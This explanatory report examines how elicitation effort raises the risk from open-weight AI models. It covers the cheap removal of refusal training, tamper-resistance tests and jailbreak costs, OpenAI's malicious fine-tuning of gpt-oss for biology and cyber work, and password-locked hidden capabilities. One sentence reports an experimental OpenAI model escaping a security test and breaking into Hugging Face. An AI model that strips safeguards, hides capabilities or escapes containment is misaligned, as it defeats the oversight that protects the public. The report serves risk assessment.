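# How elicitation effort changes the risk from released open-weight AI models

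## What are open weights, elicitation and uplift?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the *weights*, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, where the developer can monitor, restrict or end its use. The danger of an open-weight model depends partly on how it behaves at release and partly on what a determined user could later get out of it with better prompts, added tools, more computing power or further training. Getting more out of a model in these ways is called *elicitation*, and much of the disagreement about open releases is about how much it adds.

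### What a user gains and what the developer loses

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. Leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of that spending without paying for it.

People often call these models "open source", but that overstates what developers release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" instead because most such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some releases also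 carry licences that forbid certain uses, but these terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits. The important question for risk is therefore whether people can obtain the weights.

A user of a closed model sends requests and receives answers. Some developers also sell *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks, but they run it on their own machines and set the rules. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on any data, change its parameters directly, study its internal workings and connect it to any software, all on private machines. They can also share the altered copy.

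Releasing a model's weights removes most of the developer's safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans as measures that work only while the developer controls access (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). A developer can publish filters for harmful requests and answers alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The developer also can't withdraw the model. In 2025, OpenAI was able to return to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published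 that year.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and its effects remain in the weights when they are released. But users can change those weights, and AISI describes this kind of training as often easy to reverse.

Customers have also used paid fine-tuning services to override the safeguards on closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. But a company that discovers this can close the account and repair the service.

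### Who publishes open weights, and what openness is good for

As of late 2026, Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December, with 337 points on a composite index of capability, and Amazon's Ergo first among American ones, with 323. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a lead of a few months. The other Chinese developers that appear often in the research are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that date. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models,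 had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. The count excludes people who use a closed developer's own service directly.

Open weights have substantial benefits. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines and send no data to anyone. The developer cannot change or retire the copy an organisation relies on. Users can adapt a model to a language or a trade that large companies neglect. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

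Open-weight models are also often much cheaper to use. At advertised rates, one long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But running the largest open-weight models oneself takes substantial computing power and expertise. Developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure and computing costs more often than any other obstacle.

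Open weights also benefit independent research, because some work on how models function internally requires access to the weights. They help with cyber defence too. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Peter Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (*Scientific American*) that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate, because the American commercial models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

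The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk if the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, so deciding whether to release a given model still requires finding out how capable it is.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and counts how many it completes. In one of AISI's cyber tests, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million *tokens* (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. In another, they had up to 100 million tokens per run to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Different limits, or different software around the model, could have produced different scores.

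Success in such a test is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure. A model that completes a task can do it, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats success as a lower bound on capability. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may not have tried hard enough. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether such stalls came from too little hacking skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. Better supporting software might fix the planning problem. AISI added that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it had not tuned its set-up to them.

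A little notation makes the argument exact. Write *S(e)* for a model's score when someone puts in effort *e*. The tester measures one value, *S(e₀)*. A user with budget *b* can pick the best approach that *b* will pay for, and so reaches

max *S(e)*, over all *e* within *b*.

If the budget covers everything the tester did, this maximum is at least *S(e₀)* and may be much higher. The difference is the *elicitation gap*. A casual user with a laptop may never have the budget of a well-equipped laboratory, so the published score can be too high for that user. The bound also does not automatically apply to real-world tasks, which are different from the test tasks and messier.

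Elicitation can greatly change how well a model performs. A model's *scaffold* is the software that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through a task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 89 computer tasks in which only the scaffold changed, and the success rate ranged from 20% to 80%. A tester using the weakest scaffold would have measured a quarter of the success rate reached with the strongest. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

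Published scores often omit the test conditions needed to interpret them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. They argue that without such details, a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to the configuration tested.

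More testing narrows the gap, but nobody has a method that closes it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. This is harder still for open weights. A developer that keeps its weights closed can limit what customers do with the model, then test it with people at least as able as those customers. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer set those limits, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* expresses doubt that any developer can find testers to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

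In the most dangerous fields, testers also cannot safely or lawfully try the real task, so they use a *proxy evaluation*, a harmless test whose score is used to estimate the dangerous ability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count the validity of these proxies among the core assumptions of AI evaluation, and find that many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified. A proxy can overstate or understate the dangerous ability, so a score that is a lower bound on a model's ability at the harmless task may not be a lower bound on its ability at the dangerous one.

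### Effort, and three things it can do

*Elicitation effort* has five parts: compute, money, skill, data and time. Compute covers both further training and *inference compute*, the computing used when the model is run. Skill covers both machine learning and the subject in question, since a person may know how to retrain a model but be unable to tell a good virology answer from a bad one. The parts are partly interchangeable. Money can be used to rent computers and hire people, but it cannot always buy data that nobody has collected.

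Tse and colleagues sort users into four groups by their skills and resources. Ordinary users don't modify the weights themselves and rely on what others have published. Skilled developers modify models with a single computing node and public tools. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and engineer the software around it, and the best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing comparable to the original developer's. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download. The effort that matters for an open-weight model is therefore often that of the most capable person willing to share their work.

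Effort can remove refusals, draw out ability that is already present, or add ability that was not there. A measure from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) helps to keep these apart. It multiplies a model's tendency to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions, which serve as the proxy for dangerous capability. Take an invented case: a model gets 60% of the harmless questions right and answers one dangerous request in ten. The product is 0.06. Remove every refusal and it rises to 0.60, although the model has learned nothing. (The calculation assumes that the model would be as competent on the dangerous questions as on the harmless ones, and the *Toolkit* concedes that it may not be.)

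Better prompts, tools or more attempts might then raise the 60% itself by drawing out abilities the model already gained in training. Researchers can study this cleanly by hiding a capability themselves. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to reveal certain capabilities only in response to a password, then compared techniques for eliciting them without it. Nobody knows in advance which capabilities are hidden in an ordinary model, and the paper notes that people have found latent capabilities in models long after release.

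Adding an ability to a model generally takes more resources than eliciting one it already has, especially more data. Casper and colleagues report that models acquire most of their core knowledge in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text. A large gain from a brief round of fine-tuning is therefore more likely to come from knowledge the model already had than from new learning. If the developer kept a subject out of the pretraining data, the user has to supply the missing knowledge through further training or by giving the model documents to read while it works.

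In practice, one round of fine-tuning may do all three at once, and readers cannot tell from a higher score afterwards which of them caused the increase. The distinction still matters for defence, because keeping dangerous material out of pretraining can leave less ability to draw out, whereas refusal training leaves the ability in place.

### From capability to risk

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with only the other resources available, such as a search engine or a textbook. It depends on both the person and the model, so a high score for a model working alone does not establish uplift.

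A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Because test scores are lower bounds on capability, a result under the threshold is reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks because it promised to elicit with prompts, fine-tuning and tools but did not link that work to the effort it expected from attackers. Tse and colleagues propose that open-weight models count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than closed models, since fewer safeguards remain to limit the harm if the measurement is wrong.

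*Absolute risk* is the total risk that a model's capabilities make possible. *Marginal risk* is the part that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model can have high absolute risk but low marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up over successive releases to a large rise in total risk, even when each looked acceptable on its own.

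## How much effort does it take to remove a model's refusals?

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. For an open-weight model, it describes how the released version responds to people who use it as is, which a determined user has no reason to do. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% once testers had bypassed its safeguards.

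Refusal rates are hard to state as a single number even when nobody tampers with the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Testers asked each question once and did not follow up. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway, so a careless count could have included those answers as safeguard successes. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending only on the purpose stated in the request. Models also refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and autonomous operations. Safeguards are similarly uneven for cyber work. NIST, the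 US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports from a joint evaluation with AISI that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

Two models in the terrorism pilot had already been deliberately modified to remove their safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These rates show that such models will answer, but they don't measure the quality of the answers.

### The Safety Gap study

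FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, tried to measure both things together in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published in July 2025. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion) as released, then removed each model's safeguards in several ways and tested it again.

One test measured knowledge. It used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, so a model could not lower its score by refusing. The other test measured willingness. It put 1,111 open-ended dangerous questions to the model, and an automated grader judged whether each reply complied. The researchers then multiplied the two averages:

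effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the proxy test × rate of compliance

The *safety gap* is this figure after removal minus the figure at release.

The gap between a model's score at release and its score without safeguards can widen with size, even if the larger model refuses more often. Suppose a small model gets 40% of the harmless questions right and complies with 20% of dangerous requests, while a large one gets 80% right and complies with only 5%. Multiplying the two rates gives the small model a score of 0.08 at release and the large one 0.04, so the large model looks half as dangerous. If someone then removes the safeguards and both models comply with 95% of dangerous requests, the small model's score rises by 0.30 to 0.38, and the large model's rises by 0.72 to 0.76.

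The table below gives the measured results for biology, using the one deliberate removal method that the researchers applied at every model size. Each cell gives the figure at release, then the figure after removal. The estimates and gaps are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures, and the gaps use unrounded estimates.

| Model (parameters) | Accuracy | Compliance | Estimate | Gap |
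|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
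| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Scores at release are a poor guide to how these models rank once their refusals are removed. The largest Llama scores 0.03 at release and the smallest Qwen 0.38, but after removal the Llama scores 0.68 and the Qwen 0.23. Accuracy hardly changes except in the smallest Qwen, which the retraining seems to have damaged, so refusal training had left the other models' knowledge intact. The other two subjects show the same pattern at somewhat lower levels. The largest Llama went from 0.04 to 0.64 in chemistry and from 0.03 to 0.54 in computer security.

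The gap generally widens with scale, as the researchers conclude, but the growth is uneven. In the Llama family, the gap dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of dangerous requests at release. An earlier 70-billion version, which the researchers left out of their charts, complied with 39% at release and has a gap of 0.34, about the same as the 1-billion model. In the Qwen family, the gap stops growing after 32 billion parameters.

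These irregularities come from how the gap is calculated. If removing refusals leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance, so it grows when a model knows more or refuses more at release. From the smallest Llama to the largest, accuracy grew by a factor of about 1.5 and the rise in compliance by a factor of about 1.4, so greater knowledge accounts for only around half of the widening. Better refusal training would widen the gap further without making the model any more dangerous once its refusals are removed. The gap is a good measure of how far a release-day test underestimates what a determined user can obtain, but the estimate after removal is a better guide to the amount itself. That estimate rises with model size in both families, levelling off only between the two largest Qwens.

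Even that figure is a lower bound on compliance. A second removal method raised compliance to at least 98% in all three subjects for every model of 7 billion parameters or more that the researchers ran it on. They did not get it to work on the 405-billion-parameter Llama. If that model had also reached 98%, its biology estimate would have been 0.83 instead of 0.68.

Customising a model can also remove most of its refusals by accident. When the researchers retrained models as a well-meaning user might, compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from zero to 86% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 3% to 77% in the largest. Someone who adapts a model for ordinary work and shares the result may therefore unknowingly publish a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

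The researchers also looked at developers' disclosures and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested models with the safeguards removed, but OpenAI later removed the refusals from gpt-oss for its own tests.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Multiplying average accuracy by average compliance gives the right answer only if a model's ability and willingness to answer are unrelated. They may well be related, for example if developers train refusals hardest on the subjects a model knows best. The 7-billion Qwen had 75% accuracy and 43% compliance at release. Even if both figures came from the same questions, the share it would answer both willingly and correctly could be anywhere from 18% to 43%. The estimate of 0.32 is a guess within that range. The range narrows as compliance approaches 100%, because fewer refusals remain. For the 72-billion Qwen under the second removal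 method, with 84% accuracy and 98% compliance, it is 82% to 84%. The estimates for released models are therefore less certain than those for models whose refusals have been removed.

But the two figures come from different questions, a problem that high compliance does not fix. Accuracy comes from harmless questions with known answers, while compliance comes from dangerous questions for which the researchers published no answers. The compliance rate therefore includes willing replies that are wrong, and the estimate is too high if models do worse on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

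Guessing inflates the estimate as well. On four-option questions, a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score about 0.25, so the smallest Qwen's 0.38 at release is much less alarming than it looks. The raw figures also understate how much more the large models know. The largest Llama's score is one and a half times the smallest's on the raw figures, but nearly twice the smallest's when only accuracy above chance is counted.

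The more serious weakness is that picking the right option is very different from giving practical help. Someone attempting a difficult procedure needs a coherent plan, and then advice when a step fails. In the study, the multiple-choice test did not show the damage done by one removal method. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on that test stayed at 73%, but its score on harmless open-ended trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. The largest Llama's trivia score fell less, from 97% to 92%, and the second removal method lowered the larger models' scores by no more than one percentage point.

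In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the modification that produced the most harmful-looking answers, regardless of its other effects. Some of the resulting models scored high for harm but had lost much of their general ability, so they would comply with any request but be of little use. Harm scores also agree only moderately with one another. When tampering raised the score the researchers relied on, its correlation with three alternatives ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

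The estimate supports only the claim that refusals block access to more relevant knowledge in larger models, and that removing the refusals makes that knowledge available. Multiplying test scores cannot show how much the knowledge would help a real person.

### What removal costs, and whether safeguards hold

Removing a model's refusals has cost little since at least 2023. That year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Guardrails Under Test* reports that this cut the model's refusal rate to roughly 1%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* needed a single machine with eight high-end graphics processors, even for the 405-billion-parameter model, though that model took extra engineering. Such work is within reach of the group that Tse and colleagues call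 skilled developers.

Kimi K3, one of today's largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* treats this as a logistical barrier that disappears once someone with enough hardware hosts a copy without refusals for others to use. It reports that people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, and that removal has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It also cautions that results at this scale are uncertain and that performance often suffers. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compared models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, found that size gives some protection against ways of getting past refusals that take a lot of effort, but almost none against those that take little.

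The best evidence on durability comes from Hossain and colleagues, who tested the tamper resistance (how well safeguards survive a user who can change the weights) of 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model and ran 40 trials for each combination of model and tampering. To avoid counting broken models as successes, they kept only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

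The attacks worked on all 21 models, each of which scored above 0.74 in its worst case, including five versions that other researchers had modified to resist such attacks. These are the best results of a search, so they show what a patient user with spare computing power could achieve. Someone who tried one method once would often do worse. But a competent team could run 360 trials on a model this small with modest effort, and it needs only one of them to succeed.

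A developer that keeps control of its model can make bypassing the safeguards expensive. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading closed models, with no general bypass below about $14,000 for the two strongest. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put open-weight models at 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, though the ratio probably varies a good deal by subject. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* points out that a shared bypass for an open-weight model can keep working indefinitely, because nobody can patch the copies already in use.

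The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards themselves. But they can download models whose safeguards others have removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026.

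## What did OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss show?

Removing refusals gives a user access to capabilities the model already has. An attacker with more money and skill could also train the model to be better at dangerous work. In the main published test of this possibility, OpenAI trained private copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing the model in August 2025. The company called this *malicious fine-tuning*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the biology scores rose, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web, while the cybersecurity scores barely changed.

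### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues set out to imitate an attacker, whereas developers of earlier open-weight models had reported refusal rates. The imitated attacker understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, and can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker roughly matches the professional team in Tse and colleagues' grouping.

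Money may not be the main thing that stops such a team from building its own model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. If an hour costs $2, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The expertise behind a successful run and the failed experiments that come before it are probably harder to pay for.

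OpenAI used the same training system that it uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers with the assumed budget would have one as good, so in this respect OpenAI was better equipped than most of the attackers it was imitating.

The researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss only to stop refusing requests. They trained a second, with web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained a third to solve *capture-the-flag* challenges, security exercises in which players break into a program or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI published only a high-level account of the training and kept the trained copies private. It left the third danger it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, out of the study because it judged gpt-oss far from a dangerous level there and thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

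OpenAI examined how capable gpt-oss was compared with models people could already use, and whether releasing it would advance the frontier. It also examined how much the scores could rise with stronger elicitation, and how easily others could do the same after release.

For comparison, the researchers tested OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. For the cybersecurity tests, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

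The comparison with o3 was also meant to show whether the trained gpt-oss reached the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful uplift in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. If the trained gpt-oss scored below o3, it would presumably be below High too, provided the tests rank models by the abilities that matter.

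### In biology, refusals and web access made most of the difference

OpenAI's training to remove refusals cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to near 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

OpenAI then ran four biology tests of its own. The table compares the fully trained copy with human experts and with o3.

| Test | Task | Human benchmark | Trained gpt-oss |
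|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the benchmark, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers that people outside the field rarely know | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two benchmarks, close to o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the benchmark, below o3 |
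| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% | Below the benchmark, below o3 |

The effect of refusals is clearest on the long-form questions. The released model scored zero on them because it declined to answer, while the trained copy beat the estimated score of human experts.

The other three tests are mostly harmless proxies that the released model seldom refused, so any gains on them had to come from something other than removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's overall improvement to the combination of removing refusals and adding a browsing tool. Attackers much poorer than the one OpenAI imagined could do both, because removing refusals is cheap and gpt-oss could already use a browsing tool when it was released. Part of the browsing gain may still have needed OpenAI's resources, since the researchers also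 trained the model to browse better. But the specialist biology training seems to have added less than the two cheaper changes.

Spending more inference compute did not improve scores on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting questions either. The researchers had many copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer.

The two laboratory tests are the main reason for thinking that the trained model fell short of High. OpenAI aimed some of its training at finding errors in laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown this to be the model's weakest area relative to experts, but the model still scored below them. OpenAI reports that every model it tested on ProtocolQA scored below the median expert's 42%. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had already passed the expert benchmark on three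 of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's score on ProtocolQA's 108 questions could therefore strongly affect whether OpenAI classed it as High.

OpenAI's paper and model card differ slightly on how the trained copy of gpt-oss compares with o3. On tacit knowledge, the trained copy scored one point higher than o3 in the paper by Wallace and colleagues, but o3 scored higher in the model card. Small differences are to be expected, because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one. In both documents, o3 scored higher on the other three tests.

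SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, added four tests of its own. On average, the trained gpt-oss performed about as well on them as o3, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to the model card, SecureBio concluded that gpt-oss remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth. OpenAI's own tests and SecureBio's overall assessment therefore strongly support the claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3, but the average score on SecureBio's multiple-choice and written questions does not.

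gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where people often need help with what they can see. An attacker could pair it with another model that reads images, but OpenAI did not test that combination.

The trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though usually only slightly. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three other models on the long-form questions.

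OpenAI's conclusion that the release would not significantly advance the frontier of open-weight models depended partly on timing. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI found that they had largely caught up with gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released the same model a little earlier, the advance would have looked larger.

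### In cybersecurity, the training changed little

The main cyber test used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that the researchers had kept out of training. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The trained copy did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3 in the model card.

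OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. To succeed, a model had to explore the network and carry out a series of steps without help. Every model scored 0%. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all five.

The paper and the model card both report that no model solved any network without hints, but they differ on what happened when the researchers gave the models a rough plan as a hint. The paper says that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies some successes. The card says that no model solved any network even with hints.

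A score of zero is good evidence that the models lacked some skill they would need for an independent attack. It reveals little about the effect of the training, because a test that every model fails can't show whether one of them has improved. A model that sometimes succeeds could also score zero by chance. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, and a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 30 about 4% of the time. Success rates well above 10% are therefore unlikely, but lower ones are quite possible, and an attacker could exploit them by trying repeatedly.

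The researchers tried other ways to raise the cyber scores, including a different kind of fine-tuning and a scaffold that used more inference compute on each step. None raised the scores by more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

OpenAI also fitted a curve to the existing results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI calls this extrapolation naive, so the exact number means little. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

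### Why the same effort paid off in only one field

The two biggest sources of improvement in biology, removing refusals and browsing the web, added little in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused any of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training that included a browser, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something that helped it progress only 4% of the time. To keep the test fair, the researchers had blocked websites that contained solutions to the challenges. An attacker exploiting a known, well-documented flaw would face no such block, so browsing might help more in practice.

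The model's remaining weaknesses were in carrying out long tasks, not in its knowledge of security. It misjudged how long its tools would take, wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through tasks with tools before making the malicious versions, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on security problems did little to fix these weaknesses.

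This suggests that elicitation effort is likely to raise scores a lot when something removable, such as a refusal or a missing tool, is holding them down, but only a little when the developer has already trained the model hard for the ability being tested. A model released after light training could therefore have a much larger elicitation gap than gpt-oss had, even if the two scored the same at release.

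The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. The cyber training may also have failed because the data were too limited, or because the scaffold was too simple to help with planning. AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 left the same doubt.

### What "worst case" leaves out

The study's title promises a worst case, but its scores are still lower bounds. The model card says so about the capture-the-flag results, noting that better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short of the model's maximum. Their training data were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. Their scaffolds gave the model basic tools and little else, although earlier research had found that more elaborate ones improve performance. And much dangerous ability comes from knowledge of the world, which their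 kind of fine-tuning may add less effectively than further pretraining would. (In a side comparison, they found no clear sign that filtering biology data out of pretraining had lowered the model's scores.)

The tests were also noisy, with some margins of error several percentage points wide, especially in cybersecurity. TroubleshootingBench used 52 questions, so each question was worth about two percentage points. A gap of one or two points between models means very little on tests of this size.

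These weaknesses affect OpenAI's two main conclusions differently. If the researchers failed to bring out gpt-oss's full capabilities, the finding that it stayed below High understates the risk. The comparison with other open-weight models is more reliable, because only gpt-oss received the worst-case training. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking would probably have scored higher with the same training, which would have made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance.

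Those three models also lacked web access in most of the biology tests. To allow for this, the researchers looked at Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to run on DeepSeek R1. It was only a rough substitute because outsiders cannot be sure how Perplexity modified the model.

Test scores also leave out some things that affect how useful a model is to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy the model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end graphics processor, which means far more people can run and modify it than a model with a trillion parameters. Two models with equal scores could therefore add quite different amounts of risk.

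The study provides less evidence about how easily someone else could repeat the work. OpenAI tested a very high level of effort and some of the steps toward it, but left for later any estimate of what $1,000 or $100,000 would buy. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding browsing, which suggests that early spending brings the largest returns, at least for this model.

The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". That conclusion goes a step beyond the measurements, because the researchers compared abilities on proxy tests and did not observe anyone trying to cause harm.

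### METR's review and the unpublished threshold

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. They worked from an early draft, details of the training data and results from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that the company had tried the procedure on first. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after hearing their advice, so they could still influence the design.

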